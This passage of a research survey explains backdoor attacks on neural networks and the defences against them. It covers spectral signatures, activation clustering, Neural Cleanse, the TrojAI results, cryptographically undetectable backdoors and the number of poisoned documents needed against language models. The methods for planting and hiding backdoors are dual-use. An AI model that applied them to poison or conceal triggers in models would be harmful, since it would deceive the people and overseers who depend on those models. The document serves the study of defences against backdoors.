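where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If 10% of the images are poisoned, the averages have to be at least 7.7 standard deviations apart. If only 1% are, the distance rises to 24.5. The method may work at shorter distances, since this condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

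The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images per class. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Poisoned images added | Attack success rate before | Poisoned images left after removal | Attack success rate after retraining | Same error in an honest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
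| Planes labelled as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes labelled as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horses labelled as deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The method removed the backdoor in every case, even when dozens of poisoned images remained. It missed the most images where the network had learned the trigger least reliably. That fits the explanation, because training should strengthen a trigger less when the network only partly relies on it. The less reliable triggers also mean that the paper's introduction slightly overstates the attack when it claims that 250 images are enough for a success rate above 90%. That was true for several of the triggers, but not for the planes or the cars in the table.

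When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation to the raw pixels, it didn't find the poisoned images, because the differences between bird photographs were much larger than the difference made by changing a pixel. The defender needs the trained network, and that network must have learned the trigger, because learning it separates the poisoned images from the rest. Researchers still use the idea, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process program code.

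### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, similarly observe that a backdoored network classifies both a real speed limit sign and a stickered stop sign as speed limit signs, but for different reasons. This difference should be visible in the network's activations.

Activation clustering records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, groups the images by label, and reduces each image's activations to 10 numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides each group into two clusters. It assigns every image to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

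The algorithm always produces two clusters, even if nobody has poisoned the label, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried several ways of deciding:

- Relative size. Clean labels usually split into roughly equal halves, and at worst 70 to 30. With 15% poison the split was 85 to 15. But when 30% of the warning signs were poisoned, the split was 71 to 29, which could pass for a clean one.
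- Separation. A silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean labels scored up to 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.
- Reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then asks it to classify the images in that cluster. If it mostly gives them the labels they had in the dataset, they are probably genuine.

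Reclassification worked best. For example, the researchers put 9s with a trigger among the images labelled "0". A network trained without the poisoned cluster classified 90% of that cluster's images as 9s and only 1% as 0s. For each cluster, they divided the number of images that kept their label by the number that went to the most common other class. This ratio was 0.01 for the poisoned cluster and 15 for clean 0s. They suggest treating any cluster with a ratio below 1 as poisoned.

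With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was an invented signature. It also worked when the researchers merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into a single class, which shows that it wasn't just splitting each class into its natural subgroups.

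These were fairly easy tests, because at least 10% of the target class was poisoned each time. Poisoning sometimes works with much less, such as about 1.5% of a class in CIFAR-10. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean representations are also hard to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues removed some single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset, so separation probably depends on the choice of statistic as well as the trigger.

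A person can check a suspicious cluster by eye. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues made a mosaic of the images in one cluster labelled "speed limit", and it showed stop signs with Post-it notes on them.

### Clean-label poisoning

The attack in the mosaic is easy to spot because the labels are obviously wrong. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using correct labels. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) credit Shafahi and colleagues' *Poison Frogs!* (2018) with introducing the idea for image classifiers and showing that no single training image needs to look suspicious.

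The attack is possible because people and networks classify images by different features. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a network's later layers represent one picture much like a picture of something else. Shafahi and colleagues used such changes to make a network misclassify a particular image, without a trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, by Turner and colleagues, extended clean-label poisoning to triggers. Its poisoned images look like ordinary members of their class but are hard to classify without the trigger, so the network learns to rely on it.

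A human reviewer can find mislabelled poison by looking through the images, but clean-label poison has no wrong labels to find. If an attacker adds 75 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class, for example, someone who looks at one image per second can go through all 5,075 in about 85 minutes and pick out the ones that don't belong.

Clean-label poison should also pass the reclassification test, because its labels are correct and a network trained without the suspect images would probably assign the same ones. Cluster sizes and spectral scores don't depend on wrong labels in this way, but they reveal poisoned images only if those images lie apart from the clean ones. Later attacks have repeatedly violated such assumptions. In most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800.

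### Removing neurons that clean images don't use

Many people who download a network can't get its training data, and an attacker who edits the weights by hand may leave no poisoned data to find. Gu and colleagues had suggested looking for neurons that stay inactive on clean images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) turned this suggestion into a defence. It assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that the network doesn't need for its ordinary task.

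The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stop when accuracy on clean images falls by more than a set amount (4% in the experiments). The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images. The next respond only to the trigger, so removing them weakens the backdoor without changing clean accuracy. Accuracy begins to fall once the defender removes neurons that respond to clean images.

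Pruning alone left some backdoors partly working. So did fine-tuning on clean data, because it barely changes the weights of inactive neurons. Fine-pruning removes the inactive neurons first and then fine-tunes the rest. The table shows the attack success rate under each defence.

| Network and trigger | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
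| Spoken digits, background noise | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign attack looks more resistant partly because the attacker would accept any wrong answer, so every mistake on a sign with a sticker counted as a success.

The pruning results are good evidence that these networks had far more neurons in the pruned layer than their ordinary tasks required. In all three networks, the defenders had to remove between 68% and 82% of that layer's neurons before the backdoor failed, and accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level at that point.

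Fine-pruning doesn't reveal what the trigger was, or whether there was one. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg point out that removing a backdoor without identifying it would be impossible in ordinary software. In 2018, nobody could automatically rewrite a program to do the same job without the backdoor. A network can relearn part of its job from examples, so its opacity matters less to a defender, who can retrain the affected part without understanding it. The method doesn't suit every network. Another group found that it quickly reduced the accuracy of a classifier for German traffic signs.

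### Neural Cleanse

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues tried to recover the trigger itself. They argue that opacity exposes networks to backdoors because nobody can test a network on every possible input. Their method therefore searches for the inputs worth testing.

To make an honest network classify any sign as "speed limit", someone would have to repaint a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network, a small sticker is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that gives nearly all images a particular label, and do this for every label in turn. They describe a change by a mask $m$, which says how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which says what colour to replace it with:

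$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For a suspected target label $y_t$, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lvert m\rvert$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The loss $\ell$ is small when the network $f$ gives the altered images the label $y_t$. The second term, $\lvert m\rvert$, adds up the values in the mask, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. During the search, the method adjusts $\lambda$ so that the change works on more than 99% of the images. The search uses gradients, as training does, but it adjusts the change to the image and leaves the weights alone.

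The result is one mask size per label, and the defender looks for a size that is abnormally small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ten masks for a digit classifier have sizes 14, 62, 70, 74, 78, 82, 86, 90, 95 and 104. The median is 80. The distances from the median are 66, 18, 10, 6, 2, 2, 6, 10, 15 and 24, and the median of these distances is 10. Wang and colleagues multiply this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The anomaly score of the smallest mask is then

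$$\frac{\lvert 14-80\rvert}{1.4826 \times 10} \approx 4.5$$

They flag any unusually small mask with a score above 2. The mask of size 62 scores 1.2, so the defender would suspect only the label whose mask has size 14. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the smallest mask had been 52 instead of 14, its score would have been 1.9 and the defender would have missed the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored network had a label that scored above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. In a backdoored face recognition network with 1,283 people, the method flagged the backdoor's target but also 23 other people. Searching all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unpromising labels early.

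In the four networks with backdoors from poisoned data, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it, though it was often smaller. The other two networks came from Liu, Ma and colleagues, who had retrained finished models to respond to a trigger. In one of them, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered one had a mask size of 311 and was in a different part of the image, but it still activated the backdoor. A backdoor can therefore respond to patterns the attacker never chose, and a defender may find one of those instead of the original.

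The recovered trigger can also help repair the network. Wang and colleagues added it to some clean images, kept the correct labels and briefly trained the network on them. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six networks. Training on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in the four networks backdoored through poisoned data, but reduced it to 11% and 0% in the other two.

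Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on nearly any image and that the attacker has targeted only a few labels. In their own tests on German traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. Detection also became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own triggers, because a small mask was then no longer unusual. If a trigger works only on images from one class, the defender has to search every pair of labels, although Wang and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the work.

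### The TrojAI competitions

Most of these methods were first tested by their inventors, on backdoors they had planted themselves. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, provided a more independent test. It began in 2020, and its evaluators built collections of clean and backdoored models. In most rounds, competing teams submitted programs to predict whether a given model contained a backdoor. IARPA describes a public leaderboard and an analysis of results at the end of each round.

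The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models that someone else has trained. In two rounds in 2024, teams had to repair models instead of just flagging them.

Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. It was much less effective on large, complex models because the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the family of methods that includes Neural Cleanse, needs far more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially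 as the models grew.

The success of weight analysis on small models contradicts the strongest claim about opacity, that a defender can learn nothing from the weights. But a statistical oddity only suggests that a model has a backdoor, and the defender still doesn't know what triggers it. A detector built for one kind of model also usually didn't work on another, and the teams had to do a lot of work to move from images to text.

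Even a recovered trigger may mean nothing to a person. One TrojAI team entered a 2024 competition built around an image classifier with 16 planted triggers. The team recovered patterns for 12 of them, used generative AI to make the patterns look more natural, and took second place. The organisers showed the entries to 100 people, who had to pick the original trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. These are averages of the team's results:

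| Kind of trigger | Examples | Attack success rates | Average share of people who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the image | Smiley face, clownfish | 92–98% | 59% |
| Texture applied to the whole image | Jaguar fur, wood grain | 82–100% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary object in the scene | Fork, sandwich | 31–43% | 63% |

The texture triggers worked very reliably, but people did no better than chance at recognising them. Most of the other entrants also did badly on textures. The team had designed its method for patches, and the results show how much a search depends on what the defender expects a trigger to look like.

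Detectors also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit this association much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. They may account for some of the 23 extra people that Neural Cleanse flagged, whom Wang and colleagues call more vulnerable than the rest. Activation clustering detects natural trojans poorly. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), its scores for clean images overlapped with those for sets that included triggered images. A defender who finds a small change that forces a particular answer can't conclude from this alone that someone tampered with the model.

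For large language models, the report calls the older detection methods obsolete and too computationally demanding, because a trigger could be almost any text, or even an abstract idea. Newer scanners for these models try to narrow the search. The evaluators didn't have this problem when they already knew the trigger. In 40 language models built for one of the 2024 rounds, they compared each model's average internal activity when its backdoor was active with its activity the rest of the time. They then scored new inputs by how far the resulting activity lay in the direction of that difference. For a typical backdoor, an input that activated it scored higher than one that didn't 99.3% of the time. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

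The backdoor left an obvious trace, as it did in the trigger neurons of Gu and colleagues' sign classifier, but the researchers needed triggered inputs to see it. Methods that work without the trigger have to assume something about its size, its effect on the activations or the neurons it uses.

Even after finding a trigger, a defender may not be able to repair the model. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance is an unsolved problem. The methods tested in TrojAI could weaken backdoors, but a defender couldn't be sure of having removed them completely.

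## Proofs about what inspection can and cannot find, 2021–2026

An experiment can show that one detector misses one kind of backdoor, but it can't rule out a better detector. From 2021, theorists tried to prove what attackers and defenders can do in principle. Their results show that a model needs spare capacity to hold a backdoor, regardless of who can read its weights. Whether a defender can find the backdoor depends on other things, such as who controlled the training and what the defender can inspect.

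### Memorisation capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study which learning problems allow an attacker to plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The learner sorts inputs into two classes with a rule chosen from a fixed set, such as all straight-line boundaries. They assume that one rule in the set labels every clean input correctly. The attacker picks a trigger that doesn't change an input's true label, adds it to random examples of one class, and puts them into the training set with the label of the other class. The learner then picks a rule that makes as few training errors as possible.

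The memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the learner's rules can label in any combination while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly with probability 1. It measures how much a model can memorise beyond its real task. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if this capacity, counted over sets of triggered inputs, is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. A capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ triggers at once.

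Their simplest example is a linear classifier with more inputs than it needs. In its smallest version, each input is a pair of numbers. The number $x_1$ can take any value between −3 and 3, and $x_2$ is always 0 in ordinary data. The true label is "plus" if $x_1$ is positive and "minus" if it is negative. The classifier answers "plus" when

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > 0$$

Ordinary data force $w_1$ to be positive but don't constrain $w_2$, which is always multiplied by zero. Suppose the trigger sets $x_2$ to 10. The attacker takes inputs such as (−2, 0), changes them to (−2, 10) and labels them "plus". With both weights equal to 1, the ordinary input scores −2 and the triggered one scores 8, so the classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned examples. The trigger also works on new inputs, since none of them can score below 7 with the trigger added.

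The learner can't avoid the backdoor by choosing different weights that also fit the data. If the lowest $x_1$ among the poisoned examples is −2.9, any weights that fit them must make $10 w_2$ larger than $2.9 w_1$. The trigger then works on every input whose $x_1$ is −2.9 or higher.

Without $x_2$, the classifier sees only $x_1$. A trigger that preserves the true label can only turn one negative number into another, and ordinary inputs already take all of those values. A classifier that labels any of those values "plus" therefore misclassifies ordinary inputs, so the capacity is zero and no backdoor is possible. Manoj and Blum prove the same for linear classifiers in more dimensions, provided that ordinary data cover a whole convex region and triggered inputs stay inside it. But if ordinary data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. With enough spare dimensions,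 a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what ordinary data look like.

A model can have spare capacity even when ordinary data cover the whole input space. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label switches once over that range, and the learner can choose any rule that switches at most five times. Changing the label at a single point uses two switches, so the four spare switches allow two such changes. An ordinary input has zero probability of landing exactly on either point.

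The two-weight classifier contains a backdoor but is readable. Anyone who sees that $w_2$ is 1 knows that $x_2$ affects the answer, and may wonder why, since $x_2$ is always 0. Poisoning succeeds here because the model has room for another rule, not because the model is hard to read.

A learner who knows what kinds of trigger to expect can also use that knowledge to detect the attack. If the learner requires the same answer for every value of $x_2$, $w_2$ must be 0, and the poisoned examples show up as training errors. Manoj and Blum proved a general version of this result and tested it on handwritten digits. When they required correct answers under every small change to an image, training loss rose as they added more poisoned images.

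The theorems apply to deep networks only loosely. They assume perfect labels on the clean data and a learner that finds the rule with the fewest errors, which network training doesn't guarantee. Deep networks almost certainly have spare capacity, but the theorems don't predict how much poison a real attack needs. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, but it grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the learner's rules can label in every possible way. For a large network, the guaranteed number of poisoned examples is therefore enormous, while Chen and colleagues planted their sunglasses trigger with 57 images.

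### Undetectable backdoors

Spare capacity allows a backdoor to exist, but an inspector might still find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns the classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the decision on any application by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

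The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from one produced by honest training. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs don't cover a tester with unlimited time, and they rely on cryptographic assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

What the bank can look at makes a large difference:

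| | The bank can only query the classifier | The bank also sees the weights, layout and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or the planted clique problem is |
| What the company tampers with | The finished classifier | The random numbers used in training |
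| Can an outsider who has seen triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes, after seeing one |

In the version that withstands queries, the company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest and, if so, changes the answer. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, are enough to build such signatures. Without the signing key, no efficient tester can find any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. But the signature checker isn't hidden within the model, so someone who inspects the model's internals could discover the backdoor, though they still couldn't activate it.

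The other version withstands a full inspection. It covers two kinds of network. The first uses random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer's weights at random, passes the weighted sums of the inputs through a cosine and trains only the output layer. The second is similar but uses the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The company runs the prescribed training and uses the prescribed data, but its first-layer weights contain a secret pattern. For the cosine network, telling these weights from ordinary random ones would be as hard as some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the ReLU network, it would be as hard as finding a fully connected group hidden in a large random network of links.

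This is the strongest evidence that a network can be opaque to its defender. Even though the network has only one hidden layer and the bank has every weight, no efficient method of reading the weights, including any invented later, will reveal the backdoor unless the assumptions fail.

In the proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the planter controls the training, as the dishonest company in Gu and colleagues' paper does, but leaves the data unchanged. A stranger who adds photographs to a dataset has no influence over the random numbers used in training, so the proof isn't evidence that poisoned data can hide a backdoor equally well. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues briefly consider poisoning and think it would probably be detectable, because spectral signatures can find such attacks.

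The fully hidden version doesn't cover the deep networks people normally use. These networks also start from random weights, but training then changes all the layers, and nobody had shown the secret pattern would survive. The paper therefore describes the construction as a proof of concept. Signature backdoors can survive further training, because any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that gradient descent no longer changes its weights.

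The bank could also demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would help only if the bank supplied the random numbers or could check them, and it wouldn't help a bank that relies on the company to choose the procedure.

### Locks planted through poisoned labels

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, Kaneko asks whether an attacker could plant a similar lock through training data. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule can affect the model only through the labels of the training examples. The defender has the model's weights, knows how the attacker trained it, and has as many examples as the attacker used, each correctly marked as a trigger or non-trigger.

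In the proof, the defender runs the attacker's training procedure on their own examples. If that procedure taught the attacker's model to tell triggers from other inputs, it will teach the defender's model to do so about as well. Any rule that can be planted through labels can therefore be relearned from the same number of examples. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way, because the attacker's model would have to learn it first.

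To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 whole numbers below 1,024. One secret rule was that the number in a certain position had to be at least 512. The other was that the sum of the 16 numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, had to leave a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
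|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Both rules were secret, but only the learnable one produced a working backdoor, and the defender recovered it. The attacker's models trained on the harder rule memorised most of their training examples but did not generalise to new ones.

Kaneko's argument applies to deep networks as much as to simple models because it doesn't depend on a model's layout. But defenders rarely have triggered inputs, so Kaneko also tested a defender who starts with none and uses an existing search method to propose likely triggers. When the trigger was one or two pieces of text, this worked as well as having true examples. When the trigger required three to eight pieces at once, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten pieces most runs failed.

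The theorem covers attacks that use false labels, but not those whose poisoned inputs themselves carry information about the trigger. It concerns only recovering the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. Within those limits, it suggests that a poisoner can't get the cryptographic protection available to someone who controls the weights or the random numbers.

### Triggers as features of the data

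A defender who has the dataset can try to avoid these problems by finding the poisoned examples before training. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this task has no definite answer without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this more with examples than with a formal proof.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added to them. The poisoned pictures were unusual but correctly labeled, since each one did show a cat. The researchers also point to a natural trojan in ImageNet, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary model classify it as "tennis ball".

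The same dataset could come from an attacker who added hats to pictures of cats or from a photographer who likes hats. Inspecting a perfectly readable model might show that it treats hats as evidence for cats, but it wouldn't show whether someone had arranged this. Determining that would require information about where the pictures came from.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something, and choose the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks, such as a hat. To measure its strength, they consider many models trained on random parts of the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the models' average performance on images with the feature when exactly $k$ training images had it. The strength is the gain from one more such image:

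$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

They compare the trigger with other features that occur in the same number of images. As poisoned images are added to the training data, a successful trigger must be strong at some point, because the model does badly at the attacker's task with none of them and well with all of them. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker trigger first.

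The method approximates a model's output on each image as a sum of separate contributions from the training images, which gives an estimate of every feature's strength at once. If the approximation is accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than the other features by a sufficient margin, the poisoned images are provably the only set that maximises a certain score. Finding that set exactly is too slow, so in practice the method searches from many random starting points and discards the 10% of images that appear most often in the results.

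They tested this on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 small networks for each set-up. The table gives the accuracy on triggered images for four of their eight attacks, so high accuracy means the defence succeeded. Inverse self-paced learning, a rival method, assumes that poisoned images don't help a model classify clean ones.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
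|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% poison | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% poison | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 10% poison | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method worked in every set-up but lowered accuracy on clean images by roughly 2 to 3 points. The rival method did slightly better on most attacks but much worse on the last one, probably because correctly labelled poison can violate its assumption.

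The strongest-feature assumption also failed at first in another attack, which poisoned 5% of the data, about 2,500 images. Half the dataset still contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%. But they found the fault by measuring the strength of a trigger they had planted themselves, which a defender couldn't do.

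This work applies to trained deep networks because the researchers checked its assumptions on them. The guarantee holds only when those assumptions are true, and a defender can test how accurate the approximation is but not whether the trigger is the strongest feature.

### The defendability game

If some backdoored models look exactly like clean ones, a defender can instead try the easier task of checking whether a single suspicious input has activated a backdoor. For example, after a car's network labels a sign, the defender can check whether that particular picture triggered one.

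Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game over a fixed class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function from the class.
2. Chance draws one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, and may differ from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
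4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function, including its weights or code, and can draw further random inputs. The attacker may change the function in any way, not only through training data. The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already has an exception and remove it, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

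For a defender with unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the VC dimension. The best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender wins nearly always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The strategy is to learn a replacement from the suspect function's own answers on random inputs, and to see whether it agrees about the suspicious one. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the defender repeats the process and takes a majority vote.

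Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker may alter one input in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered one, and a good learner makes a wrong prediction about once in 2,000 tries. With enough votes, the defender provably wins more than 99.8% of the time. If the VC dimension is a million, the proof no longer guarantees this, because the functions are flexible enough to change one answer without changing the others. This flexibility is much like the spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's paper.

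When a defender has limited computing time, its success also depends on the class of functions it inspects. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defender can win the game for that class. But for the class of all logic circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, provided that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated. Obfuscation means rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. The attacker can then build an exception for the trigger into the circuit, and the defender can't find it even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

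Reading a model can help detect a backdoor when the model is a small decision tree. If the inputs are strings of random bits, each question splits them in half, so a leaf 20 questions down receives about one input in a million. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its output on at most one input in $2^{40}$, about a trillion. The depths of the trigger's leaf in the original tree and its leaf in the backdoored tree must then add up to at least 40, or the two trees would disagree too often. At least one of the two leaves is therefore 20 or more questions deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender only has to count the questions on an input's path through the tree being checked and raise an alarm at 20. This takes no more time than using the tree once and is much faster than learning a replacement.

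Deep networks fall between these cases. A large network can simulate a logic circuit, so if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence can work for every possible setting of a network's weights. But in the proof, the attacker obfuscates both the original function and the backdoored one. Training a network on road signs wouldn't produce such a function, and the theorem doesn't rule out a defence for networks trained in the ordinary way. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether even shallow logic circuits can be defended efficiently.

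### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender might be able to remove even an undetectable backdoor, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and prove that such removal works for some simple kinds of task. Fine-pruning is a similar, earlier approach, but it came without a proof that it works.

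The idea comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but is wrong on a random 15% of questions. To compute 7 + 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 62, and asks for 7 + 62, which is 69, and 5 − 62, which wraps around to 43. They then ask for 69 + 43, and the program returns 12, the last two digits of 112. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. This works even if the program is wrong about 7 + 5, because the user asks it other questions instead.

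In the paper's setting, the defender can query a model that is accurate on average but may give false answers, chosen by the attacker, on some inputs. The defender can easily check the average accuracy. The defense depends on an assumption about the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control. If these labels nearly follow a linear formula, and inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region, the defender can work out the right answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs.

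For example, the defender picks two other points on a straight line through the suspicious input, so that each looks like an ordinary random input. If the model's answer is 26 at a distance of 8 and 30 at a distance of 10, its answers rise by 2 per unit, so the answer at the suspicious input should be 10. The defender repeats this and takes the median, in case some of the model's answers at the other points are also false. This method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs to the formula. Learning the formula from scratch would take at least about as many labelled examples as it has inputs.

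The method magnifies small errors. If the nearer answer is 26.1 instead of 26, the estimate becomes 10.5, an error five times as large. With 100 inputs, the basic theorem requires the model's error on most inputs to be at most 1/2,000 of the final error the defender will accept.

The paper also has a version for polynomials, and one that produces a whole clean model when the true labels depend on only a few input variables or follow a shallow decision tree. None of these methods uses the weights, so making the backdoor hard to find there, even with cryptography, does not protect it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier suggested averaging a model's answers over small random changes to the input. That fails if the attacker has corrupted all the nearby inputs, while the newer method queries the model on distant inputs that the attacker couldn't predict.

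A carmaker can't yet use this method on a model that reads road signs, because it would need a formula relating the correct label for one photograph to the labels of unrelated photographs, and the paper's theorems don't provide one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real models.

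## How much poisoned text a language model needs, 2021–2026

Language models learn from more text than anyone can read, much of it from web pages that strangers can write or edit. Researchers first measured the amount of poisoned text as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of writing for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. In their experiments, 250 documents planted a simple backdoor regardless of how much clean text the model trained on. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more demanding backdoor, and 250 documents had no measurable effect.

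### Whoever writes the text also writes the label

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, the loss on a document is

$$-\sum_{t} \ln p_\Theta\big(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}\big)$$

where $w_t$ is the $t$-th token and $p_\Theta$ is the probability that the model gives it under parameters $\Theta$. An image classifier's loss has the same form, with a label in place of the next token.

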